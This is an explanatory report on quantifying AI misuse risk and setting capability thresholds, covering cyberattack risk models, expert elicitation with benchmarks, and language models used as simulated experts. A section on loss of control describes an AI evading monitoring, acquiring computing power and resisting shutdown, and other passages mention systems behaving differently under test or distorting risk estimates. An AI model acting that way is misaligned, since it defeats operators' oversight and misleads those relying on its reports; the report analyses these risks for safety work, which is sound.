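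### Who may choose

Developers gain from releasing their systems, while much of the risk falls on people who never agreed to it. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds, though they want companies to define their own for now. *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a report by the European think tank CFG, found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set intolerable-risk thresholds.

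How many deaths to risk for a given benefit is a moral and political choice that expertise can't settle. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates, which engineers and standards bodies would turn into technical requirements. It argues that no major jurisdiction has yet taken this step, and that some uses of AI, such as emergency medical decisions, have no accident record or existing consensus to start from. A national process would still leave out many of the people at risk, since a pandemic or a cyberattack can spread far beyond the country whose regulator approved the system.

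### The numbers proposed for AI

Most of the numbers published for AI in 2025 and 2026 concern severity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every developer it assessed below 25% on defining risk tolerances that outsiders can verify, and found none that combined severity with probability. xAI came closest, with a figure of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but gave no likelihood. Raman and colleagues use placeholders such as "x%" and "y%" in their example thresholds.

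*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives probabilities of catastrophe but does not set a risk threshold. It borrows a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. In the scenario, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Both figures are illustrative inputs, and no one proposes 40% as an acceptable risk.

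California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, sets a severity level for catastrophic risk, which it defines by reference to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Computer scientist Stephen Casper said in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that he and his co-authors used the same figures to define a major AI-enabled terror event because certain AI laws use them.

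On likelihood, SB 53 requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". One developer could read this as a 1 in 100 chance a year and another as 1 in a million. Both would use the same figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion, but their risk thresholds would differ by a factor of 10,000. The amount of help to an attacker that each allowed before adding safeguards might differ by as much.

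## Building the risk model

The claim that an AI system could help attackers is too vague to calculate with. A modeller has to turn it into risk scenarios that specify who attacks whom and how, then break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate.

### Choosing scenarios

Murray and colleagues build scenarios by combining an attacker, a target and a means of attack. For cyberattacks, they take the attackers from a five-level scale by the research organisation RAND, which runs from amateur hackers to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The targets come from government lists of critical sectors, such as finance and healthcare, and the means of attack come from a study of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. This gives 560 combinations, far too many to model in detail.

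They discard implausible combinations, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military targets, and favour kinds of attack that have been common. They also include scenarios where AI should matter most because it gives attackers a skill they lacked, lets them attack more often, or makes a new kind of attack possible.

Relying on past attacks is a problem because AI may change which combinations are plausible. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations within a month. A modeller relying on earlier attacks would have expected such a campaign only from a more skilled group. Murray and colleagues accept that their selection leans towards familiar attacks, but think this may be justified because they look only 12 months ahead.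 This justification is weaker for a capability threshold, which a developer may set long before it builds a system that reaches it.

Nobody can list every way a general-purpose technology might cause harm, so Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with a few key scenarios. Murray and colleagues also narrowed their scope, because they found that experts could make credible estimates only for scenarios described in detail.

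The modeller must decide how finely to divide a scenario into steps. Narrow steps are easier to match with tests of AI systems, and they show where the risk comes from. But small errors in the estimates compound. If a step has a 50% chance of success and the modeller splits it into five equally likely parts, each part should have a chance of about 87%. An expert who estimates 80% for each part puts the whole step at only 33%. Splitting a step can also exclude routes that the expert would otherwise have allowed for, such as bribing an employee instead of hacking in.

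Murray and colleagues stop dividing an attack into smaller steps once an expert can estimate each one. They leave a step whole if there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds, and they leave out steps that are useful to an attacker but not necessary.

### The risk equation

For deliberate attacks, Murray and colleagues calculate risk from four factors:

Expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

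The chance that an attempt succeeds is the product of the chances of completing each step, given that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ransomware attackers must get into a company's network (30% chance), spread through it (20%) and encrypt its files (50%). An attempt then succeeds 3% of the time. If help from AI raises the chances to 40%, 25% and 60%, an attempt succeeds 6% of the time.

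| Factor | Without AI | With AI | How AI can change it | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups attacking | 100 | 120 | Less skilled people can take part | Willingness to commit the crime, access to the AI system |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 | Automation saves time | Money and staff |
| Chance of success per attempt | 3% | 6% | Attackers do each step better | The company's defences |
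| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.1 million | Attackers demand better-judged ransoms | Backups, speed of recovery |
| Expected yearly damage | $60 million | $238 million | | |

The damage almost quadruples, even though no factor more than doubles. A developer who looked only at how much AI improved the chance of success per attempt would miss about two thirds of the increase in damage.

The last column lists risk factors that are not capabilities. If companies made it half as easy to spread through their networks, the damage with AI would fall to $119 million, even though the AI system would be just as capable. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers seemed to focus on whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and neglect how likely that harm was. They warned that this focus can make capability thresholds too strict, since attackers may lack access to the system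 or society may improve its defences.

The factors can also affect each other. If a crime succeeds more often, more people will attempt it. Murray and colleagues don't yet model this link, so experts will underestimate the number of attackers unless they allow for it themselves.

If the risk threshold limits the yearly chance of an attack rather than the expected damage, the modeller needs the chance of at least one success. With n independent attempts a year, each with a chance p of success, this is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For rare events this is very close to n × p, so multiplying 50 groups by 1 in 100,000 was accurate enough in the earlier biological example.

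### Four structures for the same attack

A modeller can arrange the steps of the ransom attack in several ways.

| Structure | How it works | What it requires | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event tree | Follows an attempt forwards through success or failure at each step | A known order of steps | Partial successes also do harm |
| Fault tree | Works backwards from the harm to the combinations of events that could cause it | A complete list of causes | Several routes lead to the same harm |
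| Bayesian network | Connects each event to the conditions that affect its probability | A probability for every combination of those conditions | One condition affects several steps, or new evidence keeps arriving |
| Bands | Places likelihood and severity in wide ranges | Agreement on the order of magnitude | Data are scarce |

In an event tree of the attack without AI, 70% of attempts fail at the start, 24% get in but go no further, 3% spread through the network without encrypting any files, and 3% succeed completely. The risk equation counts only the complete successes. The event tree also shows the attempts that spread without encrypting files, in which the intruders may still have stolen data.

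A fault tree starts from the outcome, here the encrypted files. All three steps are necessary, so they meet at an "AND" gate, where the modeller multiplies their chances. The attacker might get in either by tricking an employee (20%) or by exploiting a software flaw (12.5%). These routes meet at an "OR" gate, where the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.8 × 0.875), or 30%. This assumes that the attacker can try both routes and that the two attempts succeed or fail independently. If a failed attempt alerts the company and rules out a second, the attacker has to choose one route, and the chance of getting in is at most 20%.

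A Bayesian network can include conditions that affect several steps at once, such as the attackers' skill. Suppose half the groups are skilled, with chances of 40%, 30% and 70% at the three steps, and the rest have chances of 20%, 10% and 30%. The averages are still 30%, 20% and 50%. But skilled groups succeed in 8.4% of attempts and the others in 0.6%, so the overall rate is 4.5% instead of 3%, and the expected damage is $90 million instead of $60 million. An event tree would give the same answer only if the experts raised the chances at the later steps to reflect that groups that get in are more likely to be skilled.

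The same problem arises with AI, because its capabilities tend to improve together. In their list of open problems, Jackson and colleagues note that a system good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. But most current risk models treat their parameters as independent. Modelling the links between parameters is laborious, since five parameters form ten pairs and ten parameters form 45.

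In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) have assessors place likelihood and severity in bands that span orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. This avoids the need for precise probabilities where there is little or no historical data. Murray and colleagues report that the approach uses ten risk levels and estimates likelihood by multiplying the chances that a capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm.

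A band from 1% to 10% would contain the 3% estimate, the 4.5% estimate that allows for skill, and the 6% estimate with AI. The error from ignoring skill would therefore be harmless, but the band would also hide the fact that AI had doubled the success rate. Bands are good for finding which scenarios deserve closer study. They can support a capability threshold if the risk limit is at least an order of magnitude away from the current risk, but not if the regulator is worried about a doubling.

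Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on which structure suits which AI risk. Structures can also be combined, as Murray and colleagues do by placing small event and fault trees inside a larger Bayesian network. For a well-understood attack with few shared causes, a tree seems the better starting point because outsiders can check it by hand.

### A Bayesian network for phishing

In their paper on cyber risk thresholds, Jackson and colleagues at Berkeley show how to build a Bayesian network, using the example of phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to obtain information or access. They start from a loosely worded threshold. AI would cross it by changing attackers' methods faster than defenders could cope or by causing a rapid or dramatic shift in the threat. They then narrow the threshold to phishing and look for measurable variables, such as the realism of the messages,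 the attackers' ability to choose and research their targets, the degree of automation, and the number of attacks.

In their example network, offensive variables, such as the AI's command of language, and defensive variables, such as email filtering, affect whether an employee opens a malicious email. They call their small networks "toy" models and publish no calculated result, but an even smaller network is enough to show how the calculation works.

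They cite an experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which largely automated AI phishing achieved a click rate of 54%, about the same as human experts, compared with 12% for traditional phishing. Suppose these rates hold for every message that reaches an employee, and that an older filter stops half of all messages and a newer one stops 90%. The filter rates are invented. The chance that a message leads to a click is then:

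| | Older filter | Newer filter |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional message | 6% | 1.2% |
| AI-written message | 27% | 5.4% |

If half of companies have the newer filter and AI writes a fifth of the messages, 6.1% of messages lead to a click. If AI writes four fifths of them, the figure rises to 13.7%. If every company then installs the newer filter, it falls to 4.6%, lower than at the start. An investigator can also use the table to reason from effect to cause. When AI writes a fifth of the messages, it accounts for 53% of those that employees click on, so a successful phishing message is slightly more likely than not to be AI-written.

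This table needs only four numbers because there are two conditions with two states each. Ten such conditions would need 1,024 numbers. Some of the Berkeley variables have four states, and ten of those would need more than a million. Modellers must therefore limit how many conditions directly affect each event, or use a simple rule to fill in the table.

Standard Bayesian networks can't contain loops. For example, more phishing leads companies to buy better filters, which leads attackers to write new messages that get past them. A modeller can represent this feedback only by adding copies of the variables for successive periods, which multiplies the number of values to estimate.

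Jackson and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Networks that allow only success or failure miss partial successes, and someone has to revise the structure as attackers and defenders change. The data can also mislead, since security companies may exaggerate phishing to sell their products. An industry group recorded roughly four times as many phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025 as in the same quarter of 2020, but the count doesn't separate AI's contribution from other causes.

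The network's output also cannot be compared directly with a risk threshold, because opening an email is not itself a harm and most openings may lead to nothing. To estimate risk, a modeller would still have to add the number of messages, the later steps of the attack and the damage. The network is best seen as a detailed model of one step in the risk equation.

### Bottleneck steps

Some steps limit an attack's overall chance of success because they are much harder than the rest. For example, if an attack has three steps with success rates of 90%, 90% and 1%, then 0.81% of attempts succeed. An AI system that made both easy steps certain to succeed would raise the overall rate to only 1%, while one that raised the hard step's success rate from 1% to 3% would triple the overall rate to 2.43%.

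This often determines where a capability threshold belongs. If the risk limit allows attackers' chances to triple, as in the earlier biological example, help with the easy steps alone cannot breach it. The threshold belongs at the capability that raises the chance of success at the hard step to 3%, or to about 2.4% if AI also makes the easy steps certain to succeed. Testing can then focus on the hard step. For a similar reason, Murray and colleagues do not estimate AI's effect on cyberattack steps that already succeed more than 85% of the time, because even perfect help with one such step would raise the overall chance of success by less than a fifth.

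Rodriguez and colleagues, whose method Murray and colleagues describe, instead define a bottleneck as any step that takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources. A step can be a bottleneck under one definition but not the other. For example, a step that takes six months but nearly always works is not a bottleneck in terms of probability, yet an AI system that cut it to a week would let the same group attack far more often. A modeller should therefore consider both each step's chance of success and the time and money it takes.

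An attack may also have more than one hard step. If two steps each have a 10% chance of success, an AI system that doubles both chances will quadruple the overall chance, though neither improvement looks alarming alone. The capability threshold must then cover the two improvements in combination. A hard step is no longer a bottleneck if AI opens a way around it.

AI may be unable to help with some bottlenecks at all. If only 1% of would-be attackers can obtain a necessary material, and AI can't change that, at most 1% of attempts can succeed however capable the system becomes. If the risk would stay below the limit even if 1% of attempts succeeded, the scenario needs no capability threshold. But the developer must keep checking that the material is hard to get.

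### What a model without numbers can do

The diagram alone can show a developer which safeguards block more than one path to harm. If attackers can get in either by tricking employees or by exploiting software flaws, protecting against only one leaves the other open, whereas stopping intruders from spreading blocks both. The diagram also shows where tests are missing. For example, a set of hacking exercises may cover software flaws thoroughly but leave out tricking employees. Incident reports and experiments with human participants fit into the diagram too, so specialists can see how their evidence bears on the same path to harm.

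Without numbers, however, nobody can show that a capability threshold keeps risk below a numerical limit. An unquantified model is also harder to prove wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model predicting a tenfold rise in damage. If consistent yearly figures show no rise, its builders have to re-examine their estimates. They would have more room to argue if they had predicted only a "significant" rise.

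### Loss of control

In a loss-of-control scenario, an AI system evades safeguards or pursues goals its operators did not intend. Murray and colleagues believe their method can extend to such scenarios because these also involve an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

One could adapt the risk equation by treating the AI system as the actor. The number of running copies with enough access to do damage would replace the number of attackers, and how often a copy tries to escape control would replace attempts per year. The steps might include avoiding monitoring, obtaining computing power and resisting shutdown. The system's tendency to attempt escape would replace an attacker's willingness, and the operators' monitoring would replace a company's defences.

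The adaptation causes problems when the modeller multiplies the number of actors by the chance that each one acts. Different criminal groups make at least partly separate decisions, but copies of the same AI system may all behave alike. Suppose each of 1,000 copies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to escape control in a year. If the copies are independent, the chance that at least one tries is 63%. If either all of them try or none do, the chance is 0.1%, but the operators would face 1,000 attempts at once. Estimating each copy's chance separately doesn't distinguish between these two risks.

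The list of steps is also much less certain for loss of control than for cyberattacks. Modellers of cyberattacks can use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods based on real incidents. Jackson and colleagues note that loss of control has no equivalent catalogue and no historical analogues to build one from. Wisakanto and colleagues add that fault trees depend on knowing how a system can fail, while an advanced AI system may fail in ways its designers never considered. Its behaviour can also change when developers retrain it. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modelling such a system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

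Their answer is to start from the system instead of a list of known accidents. Assessors go through its capabilities, knowledge and "affordances" (what its tools and permissions allow it to do). They ask what harm each could lead to, and work backwards from possible harms to what could enable them. This should reveal pathways that a modeller working from past incidents would miss, though Murray and colleagues warn that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

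A bottleneck can still help set a capability threshold here. If every known pathway requires the system to avoid monitoring for several weeks, a developer can assume the system will try to do so, and test only whether it could succeed. This removes the need to estimate how often it would try, which is probably the hardest number to obtain. The resulting threshold may be stricter than necessary if the system would never try, and too lax if an unknown pathway doesn't require avoiding monitoring.

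## Estimating how capability changes each step

Setting a capability threshold requires estimating how each factor in the risk model changes as AI systems improve. In SaferAI's method, experts first estimate every factor for attackers without AI. They then repeat the estimates for attackers who have an AI system, at each of about five stated levels of capability. A computer simulation combines the estimates into a curve of yearly harm against capability.

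The estimates assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the system, because they have either bypassed its safeguards or modified an open-weight model. This is the right assumption for deciding when safeguards become necessary.

### The baseline

Murray and colleagues start from base rates, which are the historical frequencies of events, and check them against incident reports and case studies. An expert then reviews each model. For cyberattacks, the data come from police forces, government agencies, security companies and the press. Most of the data are two or three years old, which helps because they largely predate attackers' widespread use of AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* allows for some AI use in the baseline, but only of systems too weak to solve the study's easiest test task.

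These records have large gaps. Attackers seldom reveal their failed attempts, and companies may hide attacks to protect their reputation or not notice them at all. Suppose 30 of 1,000 attempts succeed, and the records include 20 of the successes and 180 of the failures. The success rate would appear to be 10% instead of 3%.

To test whether expert review catches bad values, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities in a ransomware model, along with the reasons given for them, and gave the model to one reviewer. He questioned all three. For example, the team had raised the chance that attackers could run their software on the victim's computers from 50% to 85%, and he suggested 60%. But he knew that the model might contain false values, and the three he caught were wrong by 20 to 65 percentage points. Small errors are harder to spot, and they compound over the steps of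 an attack.

### Choosing key risk indicators

A key risk indicator is a measurable quantity that provides evidence for the values in a risk model. Several kinds of evidence could be used, but each is incomplete.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) | Whether a system has a capability | How often attackers would use it, or how well it works against real defences |
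| Controlled uplift studies (people attempt a task with and without AI) | How much AI improves people's performance | The effect of future systems, or the effect on attackers nobody can recruit |
| Incident records | How often attacks happen and what damage they do | Usually, how much AI contributed |
| Expert judgment | A value for any factor, even without direct data | Whether that value is right |

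Uplift studies come closest to what a risk model needs because they compare success with and without AI. But they are expensive, and each one covers a particular system that developers soon replace with a better one. Some are also infeasible. For example, researchers cannot recruit a state's elite hackers to attack real espionage targets.

Incident records are most useful for estimating the baseline. They are of little help in estimating uplift because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, databases of software flaws typically don't record AI's part in an attack even when other sources confirm it. Estimates of the damage also vary widely between sources. Expert judgment can fill the gaps, but experts need tests or incidents to base their judgments on. Jackson and colleagues attribute the heavy reliance on experts partly to poor tests.

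Murray and colleagues use benchmarks because they are cheap and work for many systems. Benchmarks are also useful for setting capability thresholds because experts can consider a system that solves tasks no existing system can solve, which lets a developer estimate the risk before building one. But benchmark scores can be misleading. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried that developers would game the tests and that AI systems might behave differently when they detect a test. An uplift study could correct part of the curve by measuring the effect of one current system, and experts would then judge how the effect grows from there.

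A suitable benchmark must have realistic tasks that are relevant to the attack. Researchers must accept it as a sound measure, and the best systems must still score well below the maximum. Murray and colleagues also want a fixed scoring rule, because if another AI system marks the answers, a change to that system makes old and new scores incomparable. It must also be possible to rank the tasks by difficulty.

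SaferAI considered about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two. Cybench has 40 "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player must break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden piece of text. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. Neither tests the ability to deceive an employee, so experts have to infer that skill from an AI's skill at hacking.

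Benchmarks also quickly become too easy. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024, and by the autumn of 2025 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve more than half. Once the best systems solve every task, they all get the same score, and the developer needs a harder benchmark and new expert estimates.

For each factor in the risk model, Murray and colleagues pick the more relevant benchmark, Cybench or BountyBench, and about five of its tasks, ranging from easy to hard. They use only one benchmark per factor to limit the work, since two benchmarks with five levels each would require estimates for 25 combinations. Cybench measures a task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so a language model ranks its tasks in several ways and an expert checks part of the combined ranking.

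### Asking the experts

Experts estimate what value the factor would have if attackers had an AI system and a given task were the hardest it could solve. "Could solve" means that the system succeeds more than nine times out of ten, and it mostly fails at anything harder. Experts should consider the skills the task requires and what else such a system could probably do.

Murray and colleagues follow a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate":

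1. Each expert studies the risk model and the background data, then makes estimates alone and writes down the reasons.
2. The experts see one another's answers and discuss them, concentrating on the largest disagreements.
3. Each expert privately revises the estimates, or leaves them unchanged.
4. The organisers combine the revised estimates mathematically.

Experts first make their estimates alone, which keeps the most confident speaker from setting everyone's starting point. The discussion that follows is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree. People with a strong forecasting record question the experts' reasoning, because expertise in hacking doesn't make someone good at judging probabilities.

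For each value, experts give the lowest plausible figure, the highest plausible figure, their best guess, and their confidence (from 50% to 100%) that the truth lies within the range. Thinking about both extremes before settling on a best guess reduces people's tendency to be overconfident. The range expresses uncertainty about an average. If attacks have a 50% chance of success against half of all companies and a 10% chance against the other half, an expert who is sure of those figures should give a narrow range around 30%, even though the chance varies a lot between individual attacks.

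The ranges also affect the estimated risk. Murray and colleagues turn each answer into a probability distribution, which shows how likely the expert thinks each possible value is. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they use a distribution whose mean is:

Mean = (minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) ÷ 6

If the most likely number of criminal groups is 120, the minimum 60 and the maximum 420, the mean is 160. Using only the most likely number would understate the mean by a quarter. Probabilities are modelled with a beta distribution, which can be skewed towards either end but always stays between 0% and 100%.

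Getting these estimates from experts is a lot of work. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. SaferAI's ransomware model had ten factors to estimate at five levels of capability, so each expert had to supply 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons. They then had to go through them all again after the discussion.

The experts' ranges varied in quality. SaferAI reasoned that experts whose best guess was far from the group's average should be less certain and give wider ranges. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range was 0.38 on average, but for individual experts it went from 0.08 (almost no relationship) to 0.8. This test can't show who was right, since an expert who alone knew the answer would look overconfident. Some answers were also odd. One expert put a factor at a third of its baseline value, and another gave the same estimate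 for every level of capability.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about the chances of success. Their disagreement about quantities also grew with the system's capability. This may be partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no fixed upper limit.

### An example with Cybench

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), an earlier pilot study, examined one step of an attack on a large American company. In the scenario, a criminal group has already tricked an employee and must now create and install malicious software. Forecasters in another study had put the chance of success without AI at 25%.

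The experts met online for two hours and considered five Cybench tasks in order of difficulty. The easiest was to analyse a malicious script, which took the fastest human team 7 minutes. The hardest was to get past the firewall of a web application, which took five and a half hours. For each task, the experts had 7.5 minutes to read about it and make an estimate, 5 minutes to discuss it, and 2.5 minutes to revise their estimate. Seven of the 20 people invited completed the exercise, and the organisers excluded two who had misunderstood the question.

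The experts worked in two groups, and the organisers published the individual answers. The table averages the revised estimates of the five experts who gave an answer for every task.

| Hardest task the AI system can solve (fastest human time) | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
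| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues conclude that the best systems of late 2024 raised the chance of success to 30–35%, and that a system able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%.

The two groups read the same test results differently. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a system that can solve hard technical problems would help them a great deal. Group B thought the exercises were isolated puzzles, whereas creating malicious software that works in practice means handling many connected problems at once. They also thought few criminals know how to use AI well. More testing of the same kind wouldn't settle this, because the groups disagree about what success in these tests means for a real attack. An uplift study might settle it, because the groups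 predict different results. For a system that can solve the 42-minute task, Group A expects a success rate of 42% and Group B expects 28%, a difference that a large enough study could detect.

The disagreement greatly affects where a capability threshold would fall. If the risk limit allowed this step's chance of success to double to 50%, Group A's estimates would put the threshold between the two-hour and the four-hour task, while Group B's would put it beyond the hardest task.

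Discussion led one participant to cut their probability for a system that could solve only the easiest task from 75% to 30%, closer to everyone else's. For the four-hour task, though, discussion widened the gap between the groups from 18 to 25 percentage points, as each group settled on its own line of reasoning. Agreement within a group is therefore weak evidence that the group is right. In SaferAI's later study, all nine experts discussed their estimates together.

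Group A's average estimate also dropped from the 42-minute task to the two-hour task. One member thought the longer task was tedious but required less creativity, so the time people need for a task is an imperfect measure of its difficulty. However, some participants felt drawn to raise their estimates with each task just because the tasks came in ascending order.

The pilot was small and rushed, and its question was ambiguous. Participants asked how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI system could solve the task every time or only once. In the later procedure, experts have weeks to work on their estimates, they give ranges as well as best guesses, and they are told what counts as solving a task.

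### Language models as simulated experts

SaferAI's cyber models need thousands of estimates, and a single model can take a few scarce specialists up to a month of part-time work. Human experts therefore estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine models, and a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so for the rest. SaferAI prompted it to answer as five different specialists, such as someone hired to break into company networks to expose weaknesses. SaferAI also told it to analyse the benchmark task, set a range, criticise its first estimate and then give a final one. A second round didn't improve the results, so SaferAI used only one round.

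Both human experts and experts simulated by the language model assessed the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15%, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply in the risk equation, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times as high. Nobody knows which estimates are closer to the truth, but if the simulated experts are wrong, they underestimate the risk, which would set the capability threshold too high to be safe.

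The simulated experts also handled uncertainty poorly. They sometimes gave lower estimates for a more capable system, and in some scenarios their ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges. In the earlier example of 120 criminal groups, replacing the maximum of 420 with 180 would reduce the mean from 160 to 120 without changing the best guess. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives this effect as one reason AI appears to lower the risk in some of its results.

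A more basic objection is that using AI to estimate the risks of AI is circular. Jackson and colleagues note that the estimator uses the same technology as the systems it assesses, so it may share their blind spots. More capable systems might also recognise that they are being used in a risk assessment and give answers that serve other goals. Policymakers may also be less willing to trust a language model than a human expert, even if it forecasts equally well.

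Supporters of simulated experts reply that the alternative is often no estimate at all, and that a language model needs only to match human forecasters to be useful. Jackson and colleagues don't think circularity rules the approach out, but they want it tested against real outcomes and combined with human oversight. SaferAI had a cybersecurity expert check all the simulated estimates for implausible values. It also compared the language model's estimates using two benchmarks that measure similar skills, and found that they differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. This shows that the estimates are consistent, but not that they are accurate.

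The shared blind spots are easier to deal with than deliberate distortion. Human experts can estimate a random sample of the same values, which would reveal a tendency to estimate too low, as it did for ransomware. This check wouldn't reliably detect a system that distorts only a few crucial estimates. For now, simulated experts seem good enough for finding the factors that matter most. Human experts should then estimate those factors before anyone uses them to set a capability threshold.

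### Combining the estimates

The last step is to combine the distributions for all the factors into one distribution of yearly harm. Multiplying the highest plausible values together would greatly exaggerate the uncertainty. If each of four independent factors has a 5% chance of exceeding its high value, the chance that all four do is about 6 in a million.

Murray and colleagues use Monte Carlo simulation instead. A computer picks an expert at random and draws one value for each factor from that expert's distributions, with likelier values coming up more often. It puts these values into the risk equation and records the result. In the earlier ransomware example, one draw might be:

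100 groups × 25 attempts × 4% success × $0.9 million = $90 million

Another might be:

160 groups × 40 attempts × 9% success × $1.5 million = $864 million

After thousands of draws, the share of results in each range shows how likely the experts think it is that the expected harm falls in that range. Each draw takes all its values from the same expert, because someone who expects many attackers may also expect a larger share of them to succeed. Mixing experts' answers within a draw would lose this correlation and make extreme results look rarer than the experts believe.

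The computer repeats the simulation for each level of capability. The output might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| Capability of the AI system | 5% of results are below | Median | Mean | 5% of results are above | Chance that expected yearly harm exceeds $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $19 million | $50 million | $60 million | $134 million | 1% |
| Solves medium tasks | $23 million | $87 million | $120 million | $325 million | 15% |
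| Solves the hardest tasks | $28 million | $144 million | $238 million | $746 million | 37% |

The mean is higher than the median because a few very high results pull it up. In the ransomware model that the human experts assessed, the mean was higher than at least three quarters of the results. If the risk limit is $200 million a year, the mean for the most capable system in the table exceeds it, but the median does not. A regulator who wants to be 90% sure of staying within the limit would already reject the system that solves medium tasks. A risk limit therefore has to specify whether it applies to the mean, the median, or a percentile such as the 90th.

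The distribution shows uncertainty about the average yearly harm but gives little information about how much the harm varies from year to year. If the experts all agreed that each year has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that causes $100 billion in damage, every draw would give an expected harm of $100 million, and the distribution would show no uncertainty. Yet the damage would be zero in nearly every year and a thousand times the average in a year with an attack.

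If the risk threshold limits the likelihood of a large attack, the modeller should calculate that likelihood in each draw of the simulation. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, extreme losses and recommend modelling those risks separately.

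## What published estimates say for cyberattacks and biological attacks

Only a few groups have published estimates of how harm would change as AI systems become more capable. SaferAI has modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) have modelled computer worms and epidemics started by lone attackers. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked experts how likely a human-caused epidemic is, without using a step-by-step risk model.

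### Nine kinds of cyberattack

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI estimates the yearly economic damage from each kind of attack at three levels of AI use. At the first level, attackers have no useful AI. At the second, they have unrestricted use of the best systems of October 2025, which solved 55% of the tasks in the Cybench test and 12.5% of those in BountyBench. At the third, they have unrestricted use of a future system that reliably solves every task in both tests.

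| Scenario | Attackers' level (1 = amateurs, 5 = top state operations) | Expected damage with the AI of October 2025, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and payment fraud | 1 | Higher, with the largest increase |
| Data theft using bought passwords | 2 | Higher |
| Breaking into companies by phishing | 2 | Higher |
| Overloading websites and services | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against small companies | 3 | Higher |
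| Ransomware against large companies | 3 | Lower |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | 4 | Higher |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | 4 | Higher |
| Espionage | 5 | Lower |

Expected damage rises in seven of the nine scenarios, and a system that solved every test task would raise it further. The increase is largest for phishing because AI can already write personal messages and collect information about their recipients. Otherwise, the increase isn't clearly related to the attackers' skill, so the models don't support the idea that AI mainly helps beginners.

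The two decreases are doubtful. Both come from simulated experts' estimates, which were based on the reasoning that the AI tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Their narrower ranges also lowered the average. Human experts assessed only one of the scenarios, ransomware against small companies, and they expected a much larger increase than the simulated experts' estimates showed. The safer reading is therefore an increase in at least seven scenarios.

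In the data theft scenario, AI raises the damage by leading to many more attacks, though it doesn't improve the chance that an attack succeeds. In the scenario with large companies, attacks succeed more often with AI, but the expected damage falls because the simulated experts predicted lower ransoms.

SaferAI uses logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, to compare the four factors in the risk equation. In the earlier ransomware example, the number of groups grew by a factor of 1.2, attempts by 1.5, the chance of success by 2 and the damage per success by 1.1, so total risk grew by a factor of 3.96. Each factor's share of the increase is the logarithm of its growth divided by the logarithm of the total growth. The chance of success therefore accounts for log 2 ÷ log 3.96, or 50%, of the increase. Attempts account for 29%, groups for 13% and damage for 7%.

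By this measure, no single factor is the largest contributor in all nine of SaferAI's models, so how much a developer would miss by looking only at the chance of success depends on the scenario. The number of attempts per attacker is never the largest contributor, because the simulated experts thought frequent attacks would attract the police and that attackers lacked the infrastructure for them.

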